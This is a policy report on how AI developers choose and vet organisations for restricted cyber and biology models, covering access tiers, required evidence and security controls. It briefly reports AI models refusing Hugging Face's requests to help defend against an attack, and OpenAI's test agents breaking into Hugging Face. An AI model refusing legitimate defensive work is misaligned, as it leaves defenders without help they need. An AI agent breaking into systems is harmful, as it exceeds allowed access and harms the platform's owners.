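| Keystone defenders | High | High | Operating-system makers, cloud companies, large security vendors | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy, water and transport operators | First, with extra support |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent researchers, bug hunters, university laboratories | Second |

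Anthropic's choices fit this scheme closely, whether or not it had the scheme in mind. Most of its launch partners were keystone defenders, and the June expansion added power, water and health care. OpenAI admitted individual researchers much earlier. According to the framework, those researchers would probably be the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. Something similar happened with Astra, when individuals kept their Blue access but could not get the newest model with fewer refusals.

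### An example from the water supply

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in the small computers that open valves and run pumps at waterworks. Four candidates want to use it: the company that makes those computers, a town's water utility, a security firm that watches the networks of many utilities, and an independent researcher.

The town has the most to lose from an attack, but may be the least able to use the model. It can't rewrite the manufacturer's code, its equipment may be decades old, and it may have nobody who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. The manufacturer can correct the code once and send the fix to every customer, so it should get access to this model first.

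However, admitting only the manufacturer could leave the town worse off for a while. A published fix gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, and a model like Mythos can exploit a known flaw very quickly. If the town takes three months to install the update, it is exposed for most of that time. That is a good reason to admit the security firm at the same time as the manufacturer, because the firm can watch for attacks on many utilities while they install the update. The researcher comes later, unless the manufacturer has gone out of business or ignores reports, which would make outside help much more valuable.

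The town may need a different capability. In 2020 attackers got into Israeli water systems through exposed remote controls with weak login protection. A model that checked the utility's settings might have stopped them, but one that found hidden flaws would not have, because the attackers did not exploit any major software flaw.

Institutions with less mature cybersecurity usually need human help as well as a model. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. In September it also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with cybersecurity. The pilot is meant to train staff and help them check what the model finds.

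A developer can also fail to foresee who will need access. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused its requests, and it turned to an open-source Chinese model. An application that takes weeks is little help to a company under attack, so a developer that ranks institutions also needs a quick way to admit one in an emergency.

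### Safety testers

Safety testers need access for a different reason, so the tests above are a poor way to choose them. A laboratory with five staff may have no customers to protect and no software that others depend on. The choice should depend on whether it can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and whether it is free to report them when the developer would prefer a better result.

In April 2026, OpenAI treated government bodies that test models differently from those that want to use them. On April 14, it was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies for their own use. Two days later, it announced that it had given the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its cyber abilities and safeguards. Testers have to be able to attempt misuse under controlled conditions, whereas an agency protecting its own networks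 has to show that it will use the model properly.

Developers can also find testers by inviting applications. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. *Early access for safety testing* asked applicants either to build new tests or to develop controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause significant harm. It encouraged scenarios that were impossible with widely used models, which amounts to asking for evidence of marginal risk. OpenAI said the scheme did not replace its formal testing.

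An open call can bring in skilled people whom the developer has never heard of, but it doesn't make them independent, because the developer still chooses among the applicants and controls whether they see the next model. A tester who depends on early access for their work has a reason to soften criticism. Developers could reduce this problem by promising access for a fixed period and letting testers publish without approval.

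Defensive partners are a weaker substitute. OpenAI's May announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber included praise from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. These companies have deep security expertise, and their experience is useful evidence that the models help defenders. But they are also business partners, and their role was not to judge whether OpenAI should release the model. Astra's "alpha testers" were in a similar position, since OpenAI chose them mainly for what they protect. According to ITPro, OpenAI was also working with governments and AI safety organisations to test Astra.

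### Rivals, volunteers and countries that wait

Selective access can change which security companies succeed. They used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Anthropic had not published criteria for them to meet, so lobbying was the obvious course, and it favours companies that already have the contacts and staff to do it.

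The advantage can grow once a partner starts selling what it builds. In August OpenAI let Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks put its models into products and services for their customers. Ordinary Daybreak customers may use the models only for their own security, and need to go through a separate partner programme to serve others. A small security firm outside that programme could have to compete with products it cannot match. In June Axios treated this as something to watch for, but gave no example of it happening.

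The developers have a financial interest in whom they admit, since they sell to the institutions they choose. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access, but the company could still review its largest customers' applications first.

Volunteers who maintain open-source code have a different complaint. Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher tiers are closed to them if they apply alone, even though one volunteer may maintain code that thousands of products contain, and so matter more to public safety than a medium-sized bank.

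The companies mainly reply that maintainers can benefit without having the strongest access themselves. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the project as a way to help maintainers who face large numbers of newly found flaws. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source projects outside the partnership, and in August it announced a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure such projects. OpenAI said in April that it had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

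This help is substantial, but most of it comes as credits, and volunteers may lack time more than computing power. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing flaws. By Anthropic's first update on the open-source scans, the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical, and people had carefully checked 1,752 of them. The August fund supports work on fixes, but it also provides credits rather than cash. Cash can pay a maintainer to spend a week on repairs, but Anthropic donated only $4 million in cash, compared with $100 million in credits for Glasswing.

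Poorer countries also tend to wait. Free Press Journal reported in *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* that only a small number of organisations in India got Mythos Preview in June, and that their names were not disclosed. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 later that month after the government suspension, selected US organisations got it first, according to Edwards (2026) in *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*. OpenAI's September commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support also starts with the United States, where its priorities include water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI said it intended to extend the model to partner countries within weeks.

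Anthropic can fairly answer that most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. If Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone's software, a user in Nairobi gets the update too. Admitting such organisations does much less to protect software that only one country uses, such as a tax office's own records system, which nobody in the first group of partners had a reason to check for flaws.

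Since August, Anthropic and OpenAI have widened access to their restricted models by putting them inside products. Anthropic's business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes. Customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so it is much harder for a dishonest one to steer it towards an attack. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services of their own in September. A hospital can now benefit from a restricted model without being vetted for direct access.

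Small institutions can buy the protection without hiring experts to run the model, so for them this is probably the most useful answer to the fairness complaint. It does little for rivals of the chosen security companies, since a hospital may well buy its protection from a firm that had early access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best host for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could choose partners without also selling to them. For now the two companies still run the selection, though the US government takes part in it for Anthropic's highest tier.

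## Checking who the applicant is and whether the work is genuine

Once a developer has decided which kinds of institution it wants to admit, it has to find out whether a particular applicant is one of them. An application is a set of claims by somebody who wants the model, and a reviewer has to settle four things about it:

- whether the institution exists
- whether the person applying speaks for it
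- whether it does the work it describes
- whether that work needs the restricted capability

Good evidence of an applicant's identity, experience or need for restricted access does not make up for a gap in the others. Someone who applies in the name of a large hospital may be a former contractor whose hospital email address still works. A new company with an honest director may never have tested anything. A real testing firm may mostly do work that the public model can already do.

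### The institution and its representative

People can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as individuals or on behalf of a business. As of early December 2026, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask them to take a live selfie on a phone. A person applying for an organisation needs the same things, plus the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.

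The ID and selfie show that the person holding the phone is probably the person on the document. This gives the developer the name of a real person to pursue if something goes wrong, which may deter some people, but it doesn't show who that person works for. The registration number shows that a legal entity exists, which is weak evidence by itself because in many places anyone can register a company within days for a small fee. Registration numbers are also public, so an impostor can copy one from a real company. The number is more useful for finding the entity in the register, where a reviewer can compare its founding date, address and directors with the rest of the application.

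To check that the applicant speaks for the organisation, Anthropic accepts applications only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account, and tells organisations to apply from their own email domain if they have one. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company have to run a command or complete a similar step in their cloud account to show that they control it.

OpenAI lets any user start an enterprise application for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a two-step process for access to the company's biology models. A verified member with authority to represent the organisation can apply, and a verified owner or administrator later accepts the terms and authorises activation. If the applicant and the person who accepts are different people, an impostor has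 to fool or control both.

These steps mainly prove that the applicant controls an account. Someone who has stolen an administrator's login would pass them, and so could a junior technician who administers the account but has no authority to commit the company. A reviewer could catch many of these cases by calling the company on a number from a public source and asking whether it knows about the application.

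Approval may also cover only one of a company's accounts. In September 2026 a small software business published its approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval applied to a single account number, and a team with several accounts had to apply for each. Anthropic kept that rule when it introduced its three tiers in October, so a company's chat account and its account for programmers need separate approvals. For OpenAI's Daybreak, one approval covers both. Anthropic's rule means more paperwork for large companies, but it stops one approved department from giving a whole corporate group access to the model.

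### What Anthropic's tiers permit

The tiers refer to penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points, and to red teams, which are groups that do this by playing the part of an attacker.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Daily security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
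| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testing team does mainly offensive work | Organisations that need high-risk tests of systems such as flight operating systems |
| Account needed | Any paid plan | Enterprise or programmer (API) account | Enterprise or programmer (API) account |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

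Every tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a customer with Specialized Access still can't use Mythos for restricted biology.

Anthropic asks most directly about need at its top tier, Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access, the next tier down. This applies proportionality by making applicants justify the extra access. For the other tiers, applicants describe what their team does and how it will use Claude, and the reviewer has to work out whether they need the access.

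Many applicants won't need restricted access. Anthropic's public models can review code, fix known problems, sort security alerts and, since September, look for flaws. That month, Anthropic still didn't allow Fable to be used for writing exploits, penetration testing or scanning compiled programs whose source code the user doesn't have. A reviewer could ask an applicant for a few real tasks that the public model blocked, and then try them. Unlike most claims in an application, the claim to need restricted access can be tested without relying on the applicant's word.

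### Evidence that the work is real

Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work but don't have to submit proof of it, which helps to explain the two-day target. Red Team applicants must submit proof, and what is required depends on their type of organisation.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme: the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. Also the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill, which can be staff certifications, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted internal test report. |
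| Security or testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO. |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of these: business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and one item less than a year old that shows real client work: a test report or statement of work (either can be redacted), or a reference from a client. |
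| Government red team | The team's name, leader and approximate size, the same confirmation about approving tests, and one proof of skill from the in-house list. |

Operators of critical infrastructure can cite a legal security obligation in their sector as proof that they have a security programme, but they must also show that they are listed in the sector's registry. A company that relies on an outside testing firm can't apply on the firm's behalf, because Anthropic wants the firm to submit its own application.

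Accreditation is probably the best evidence on the list. CREST is an industry body that accredits testing firms, CHECK is a British government scheme for firms that test public-sector systems, and a FedRAMP 3PAO assesses cloud services for the US government. In each case an outsider has examined the firm, which could lose business if it lost its accreditation. This gives the firm a reason to behave well, although it may not deter a dishonest employee.

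FIRST, an international association of security response teams, admits new members with the sponsorship of existing ones, so membership shows that other professionals know the team.

A personal certificate is narrower evidence because it shows a person's skill but little about their intent. To earn the OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, a candidate has to break into practice machines within a time limit. A testing firm needs people who can do this, but a criminal gang could use them too. The certificate also belongs to the person, who may leave the firm a week after approval.

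CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a credit in it is recognition for finding one. A credit is slight evidence of good conduct as well as skill, because the finder let the flaw become public when they might have sold it. But one recent credit can be enough under Anthropic's list, and credits have become easier to earn now that anyone can look for flaws with Fable. A company founded last month could find a minor flaw in a little-used program, report it, and apply without a year of registration or any sign of a client. Anthropic warns that matching a row in the list doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more, and they probably should when a firm has nothing but one credit.

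For an in-house team, an annual report or a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, helps show that the company takes security seriously. A SOC 2 Type II report is stronger evidence because an auditor has checked whether the company's controls worked over a period of time. None of these documents shows that the red team is competent, so Anthropic asks separately for proof of skill.

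The confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test is the item most directly related to actual misuse. It is also the hardest to verify, because the tests haven't happened yet. When an organisation applies, a reviewer can only check that it has an approval procedure and that the named approver has that authority.

Anthropic tells applicants to send links it can check itself, such as links to a public registry or the certificate issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on each document must match the applicant's. These rules make forgery harder because a forger would have to change somebody else's records.

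### A firm of eight people applies

Suppose an eight-person firm in Ohio tests websites and office networks for regional hospitals and law firms. It registered three years ago. The firm has no accreditation or CVE credits, although one of its testers earned a CVE credit in an earlier job. It wants Red Team Access because Claude stops helping when the testers try to write an exploit to show a client how serious a flaw is.

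The firm's Team plan allows only Defense Access, so the firm opens a programmer account and sets up billing. One of the owners, who administers that account, signs in with a company email address and applies as a business. The owner has to get the application right the first time, because Anthropic doesn't allow changes after submission.

The tester's old credit doesn't count for the firm, so the firm uses the route for smaller companies. The owner sends:

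- the legal name, address and registration number, along with the owner's own photo ID
- a link to the page that advertises the firm's testing services
- links to the issuer's records for two testers' certificates
- a redacted report from a test in March

The owner also describes the firm's work and attests to a list of security controls, including background checks. If only one of the eight had a certificate, the firm would not meet the requirement, however skilled the others were. It could then send a second tester to take an exam, or report a flaw under the firm's name and apply through the main route.

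The reviewer can look up the firm in Ohio's business register in a few minutes and confirm that it is more than a year old. The issuer's page shows that two named people passed their exams, but not that they work for this firm. An email from each tester's company address would help establish that. The services page proves little, since the firm wrote it. The report may show real expertise, but the firm has blacked out the client's name, so the reviewer can't ask the client about it.

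A client reference would be stronger evidence. The firm may choose to submit a reference, a report or a statement of work, but a careful reviewer could ask for the reference whichever it chooses, then call the hospital's main number and ask for the head of IT. In 2018 the US Justice Department said that the hacking group FIN7 had run a front company called Combi Security, which advertised penetration testing and listed some of the group's victims as clients. The website would have looked fine to a reviewer, but a phone call to one of those clients would have exposed the company.

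While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for. The Ohio firm has passed business verification and described real security work, so it could have Defense Access about two days after applying. Its staff could then use Claude to confirm flaws and analyse malicious software, but not to write exploits.

They also couldn't use it for clients yet, which is a serious limit for a company whose business is testing other people's systems. To do that, the firm has to register a managed service run by its own staff. It must describe how the service operates and what clients receive, and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. The firm can register as soon as it holds any tier, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

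If Anthropic meets all its targets, the firm has Defense Access on day 2, an answer about the service around day 9, and a decision on Red Team Access around day 14. In December 2026, the Red Team Access decision is likely to be late.

If Anthropic approves the firm, the owner can give Red Team Access to up to 75 users, but only to people on the team named in the application, so the firm can't add freelancers during a busy month. The access doesn't turn on until the firm assigns it to a separate workspace. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm keeps Defense Access and may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The short wait helps an honest firm that sent a broken link, but it also lets a dishonest one keep trying, so reviewers should compare each new application with the last and ask why an address or a client has changed.

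### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the Blue and Red tiers. Axios reported that Blue came with GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and that Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber.

By 30 November, OpenAI's Blue tier covered work similar to Anthropic's Defense Access, and its Red tier covered work similar to Red Team Access. OpenAI has no third tier, but its separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber works rather like one. OpenAI must also verify an organisation's security setup before anyone there can use that model.

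Individuals must be at least 18 to apply for Blue, and OpenAI says some may get Red as an exception. Companies and governments have their own application routes. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI's application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires applicants to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI also writes there that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

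OpenAI names the factors it weighs, including identity, risk and intended use, but neither page lists accepted proofs the way Anthropic does. This lets reviewers admit an unusual applicant, such as a brilliant team of three with no certificates, and an impostor knows less about what to fake. But an honest firm can't tell beforehand whether it is likely to pass, and an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI treated two similar firms alike. Anthropic's list is better in both respects, and publishing it has fairly little downside because its reviewers still have discretion to refuse.

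OpenAI's rule that a purchase alone does not guarantee access also gives its reviewers grounds to say no if a sales team presses for quick approval of a large customer. The rule would be stronger if OpenAI also said that the size of a contract plays no part in the review, because the word "alone" leaves open the possibility that it does.

An applicant's organisation can matter more than the applicant. With the model GPT-6 Astra, someone with Blue approval gets fewer refusals if their organisation has Red approval, and the standard safeguards otherwise. Two equally qualified analysts could therefore get different answers to the same question because of where they work. This makes sense only if the organisation supervises its staff, which neither a company register nor a certificate can show.

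The Ohio firm would have to ask OpenAI how the rules apply to its business. OpenAI permits customers to test systems they don't own with explicit authorisation, but it limits Daybreak to internal use and directs customers with external-facing work to its partner programme. A test the firm's staff carry out for a client seems to fall between internal use and external-facing work.

### Checks on biology applicants

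Vetting mistakes can do more harm in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) reports that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model wrote them. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, but the main safeguard is the decision about who gets access.

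OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, appropriate governance and the ability to control who uses the model. For applicants outside government, it adds business verification and compliance screening. It says these checks help confirm that applicants are authentic and reduce the risk from fraudulent or hard-to-trace ones, but it doesn't specify what the screening includes. In banking, such screening usually means comparing a customer and its owners with lists of people and companies under sanctions. This catches known offenders, but a clean result is weak evidence about an unknown laboratory. Government applicants have a separate route for approved work in areas such as public health preparedness and biodefence.

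The system card also has evidence on whether an applicant needs the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on genomics. The gap was larger for finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, at 53.3% against 44.1%. A chemist whose questions GPT-5.5 already answers would therefore gain little from GPT-Rosalind-5.5. A scientist has a much stronger case if GPT-5.5 refuses to answer their legitimate questions, or if they need help when experiments fail.

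By November, OpenAI had split access to GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 model. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access.

Confirming that an institution exists, the first of the four checks, establishes little when the applicant is from a university. A large American university may have hundreds of laboratories, and most have no use for a restricted biology model. OpenAI therefore warns that a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or laboratory. Under its academic plan, which is limited to US universities, the head of the laboratory or a designated leader applies.

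Biologists have no close equivalent of a CVE credit or a penetration-testing certificate. Published papers show past work, and a reviewer can find them without the applicant's help. Approval from a university's biosafety committee may be better evidence, because it covers a particular project and comes from people who have looked at the plans. OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls in its older special access programme for life scientists.

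Anthropic has published less about its Life Sciences Verification Program than about its cybersecurity programme. In September it announced that it had developed the life sciences programme with the US government, and that participants would use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stayed in place. By November it was inviting life scientists to apply. Neither the September announcement nor the product page for Mythos 5.2 lists the evidence a biologist must provide or gives the length of a review. A small drug company can't tell from them whether it would qualify, whereas the eight testers in Ohio can work out in an afternoon whether they qualify for the cybersecurity programme.

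Anthropic uses a simpler check for a discounted plan for scientists that it announced in August. It verifies the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the other researchers. At worst, a mistake there means that someone pays too little. If Anthropic used the same method for Mythos, a professor would be vouching for every student and visitor in the laboratory, and Anthropic's reviewers might never learn their names.

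## Checking whether the institution can keep the capability safe

An honest institution with useful work to do can still be a bad risk. The model answers anyone who gets into an approved account, including a thief, a disloyal employee or a friend who borrowed a tester's login. A government might also order the institution to hand over its access.

In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing launched, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a theft in August 2025 that began with a supplier. Attackers stole the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used that approved connection to take large amounts of data.

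### Security controls by tier

Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program have to formally state that they have specific security controls. Anthropic asks for more at each higher tier, and will tighten the rules for the lowest tier on 15 December 2026.

| Control | Defense Access, until 14 December | Defense Access, from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
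| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | The same, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days | Not allowed | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Accounts on the company's own domain | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Devices | No rule | No rule | Controlled by the organisation | Also centrally managed, with malware protection |
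| Outbound network controls | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Background checks | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |

The login rules are meant to protect against stolen accounts. Multi-factor login requires a second item besides the password, often a six-digit code. A thief can get around this by building a fake login page and passing the password and code that an employee types there to the real page within seconds. A phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, works only with the web address where the employee registered it, so the thief can't get enough from the fake page to log in.

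An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Anyone who copies the key can use it from anywhere, and programmers often leave keys in code that other people can read. If a key lasts seven days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, which is long enough to write a lot of exploits.

Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation. A program proves its identity through a system its company already uses, such as a cloud account, and receives a short-lived token. The program must renew the token at least 30 seconds before it expires, according to *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Renewal is automatic, so nobody needs to store a long-lived secret.

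Anthropic's rules for the higher tiers don't quite match. Applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but anyone using the Console, the website where customers manage programmer accounts, must turn keys off altogether before access will work.

Company accounts and devices help most when somebody leaves. The company can close an account on its own domain and lock or wipe its own laptop, but it has little power over a former employee's private email address or home computer. Single sign-on makes removing access easier, because disabling one login shuts the person out of every connected service.

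A security key does not stop malicious software already on the laptop from waiting for the employee to log in and then using the open session. Anthropic explicitly requires malware protection only for Specialized Access. Red Team users can also write exploits, so there is a good case for requiring malware protection of them too.

Outbound network controls limit where a computer can send data. They make it harder for an intruder to send stolen exploits out, and they can contain the model. If a tester tells an AI agent to attack a client's website, the controls can block the agent from reaching anyone else's. A testing firm would have to change the permitted addresses for each job.

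Background checks are the main control on the list against disloyal staff, but they are weak. They can turn up a past conviction but not predict whether someone will take a bribe next year. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage over the company's AI data centres. Someone can pass every check when hired and turn against the employer later, so the institution also has to monitor how staff use their access.

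Careless sharing depends partly on how an account is set up. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access switches on for every user, whatever their job. Enterprise and Console customers can limit it to a role or a workspace, and Anthropic advises them to use a separate one for each tier. Another gap is that when the tiers began in October, Anthropic let existing members keep their current access under their old terms, including the old security requirements.

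### Three tests for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's biology programmes depend more on how an institution supervises its people. GPT-Rosalind's first customers in April included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* set out three tests for applicants during the model's research preview.

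- **Beneficial use:** the organisation does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefence.
- **Governance and safety oversight:** it has clear processes for reporting misconduct and complying with rules, controls against insider risk and misuse, and a designated person accountable for safety.
- **Controlled access and security:** it gives access only to people with a defined and approved need, gives them no more than they need, removes it promptly, and protects accounts from compromise.

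According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), the preview ended on 11 September, when the company made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide. Reviewers can expect more applicants they know little about, which makes the governance test more important and harder to apply.

OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who use its mainline models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer ticks statements about its governance and warrants that they are true for as long as it takes part. They cover a way to report misconduct (such as an anonymous channel), basic insider-risk controls, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer also promises to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

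Suppose a junior researcher notices that a colleague keeps asking the model how to make a virus harder to treat. The colleague may have a good reason, but the researcher needs a named person to report it to, someone who won't punish them for raising it and who has the authority to look at the records and suspend the account. Without one, a warning from OpenAI could also go unread in a shared inbox for a week.

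OpenAI's examples of insider-risk controls are regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, meaning that no single person controls a sensitive process from start to finish. A large company such as Amgen can do this easily enough. In a university laboratory with six people, the professor may be the applicant, the administrator, everyone's supervisor and the named lead. If the professor misuses the model, nobody in the laboratory is responsible for noticing. A reviewer could ask such a laboratory to give that responsibility to somebody outside it, such as the university's biosafety officer.

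### Independent proposals for biology

The most detailed independent proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It sorts tools into four risk levels. The lowest includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

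The checks depend on the risk level and on whether users get the model itself or only send it requests through a hosted service. For a tool at the highest risk level, anyone who wants the model itself needs a specific project that requires it. The developer should check the project plans, for example by looking at grant papers or contacting a second person at the institution. For hosted access to the same tool, an identifiable, legitimate user needs only a reason to use it. Carter and Butchello accept the lighter check because a host can monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place.

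The framework requires almost nothing of the recipient's own security, and has no rules on security keys, laptops or insider-risk programmes for users. Its main protection against diversion is a licence that forbids passing on a high-risk model. The developer could reinforce this by keeping the weights where nobody can download them.

Fairness is one reason to ask for less. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. A laboratory in Ghana with a real malaria project could produce its grant letter in an hour, but it might have no money for managed laptops.

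OpenAI still has good reason to ask for more with GPT-Rosalind. At least in June, it relied mainly on vetting, so a thief who got into an approved account would have met fewer barriers than on an ordinary one, however sound the approved research project was. Also, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework is for tools trained on biological data, so it only partly fits a language model that can help with a whole research project.

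In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also want developers to concentrate on the user. They argue that keyword filters and output screening work badly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose three tiers of know-your-customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. If they are right about the filters, a security failure at an approved laboratory matters even more, because the developer has little else to stop the intruder.

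OpenAI could adopt a check used by companies that make DNA to order. Carter and Butchello report that, for the riskiest orders, these companies often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Unlike a ticked box, the signature comes from someone other than the customer.

### Judging the institution's surroundings

A well-run institution can also lose control of a capability because of where it is or who owns it. In October Anthropic listed the legal and regulatory environment, the risk of diversion and the risk of compelled access among the reasons it might refuse an applicant. It also considered whether the applicant mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic has since dropped the list from its published rules, so an applicant refused in December would find less in them to explain the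 decision.

Compelled access is the hardest of these risks for an institution to reduce. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Even if a security company with an office in Shanghai had excellent login rules and honest staff, the staff might still have to run requests for an intelligence agency or hand over the flaws they had found. Security controls don't help much, because the people who operate them receive the order. The developer could still cut off the account if it found out.

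Democracies make such demands too. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it a way into users' encrypted backups. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking which governments can give orders to the institution, whether it could challenge an order in court, and whether the law would let it tell the developer, than by sorting countries into safe and unsafe ones. Where the institution's staff and records are located often matters more than where it is registered. The developer might approve a company's Dutch office but exclude one in another country.

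To assess the risk of diversion, a reviewer can look at the firm's owners, sister companies and main customers. A firm with five testers that asks for 60 seats needs to explain who the other 55 people are. A firm that earns most of its money from a company whose own application Anthropic would refuse needs to explain that relationship.

These tests are hard on honest applicants because some of the factors, such as their country's laws, are beyond their control. A proportionate approach would be to offer a lower tier of access, or access for named staff in one office, before refusing altogether. Publishing the factors would also help, since a company that knows ownership matters can explain its ownership in the application.

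### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide which threats a reviewer should prioritise. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts. They studied outside evaluators who test a developer's closed models, but many of the same threats apply to customers.

They group the threats by how they arise. Structural exploitation means stealing a model, learning enough to rebuild it, or altering it. Adversarial probing includes jailbreaks. Operational failures include accidental exposure. Stolen credentials and access that stays open too long can make any of these threats worse. All of them can lead to weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm.

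The matrix shows how much each kind of access, from sending requests to changing the model's weights, contributes to each of these threats. A high rating means the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, a medium rating means it helps meaningfully, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with the context.

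The eight-person testing firm in Ohio would only send requests, so the row for query access applies. The right-hand column below adapts RUSI's ratings to a customer with Red Team Access.

| Threat | RUSI's rating for query access | Adjustment for the Ohio firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Lower: a thief would need a huge number of answers to train a copy, and eight people produce few |
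| Capability reconstruction | Low | None |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | None: the firm can't change the weights |
| Jailbreak | High | Lower for exploits, which the firm may already write; still high for banned work |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Higher: an intruder would have a model that writes exploits |
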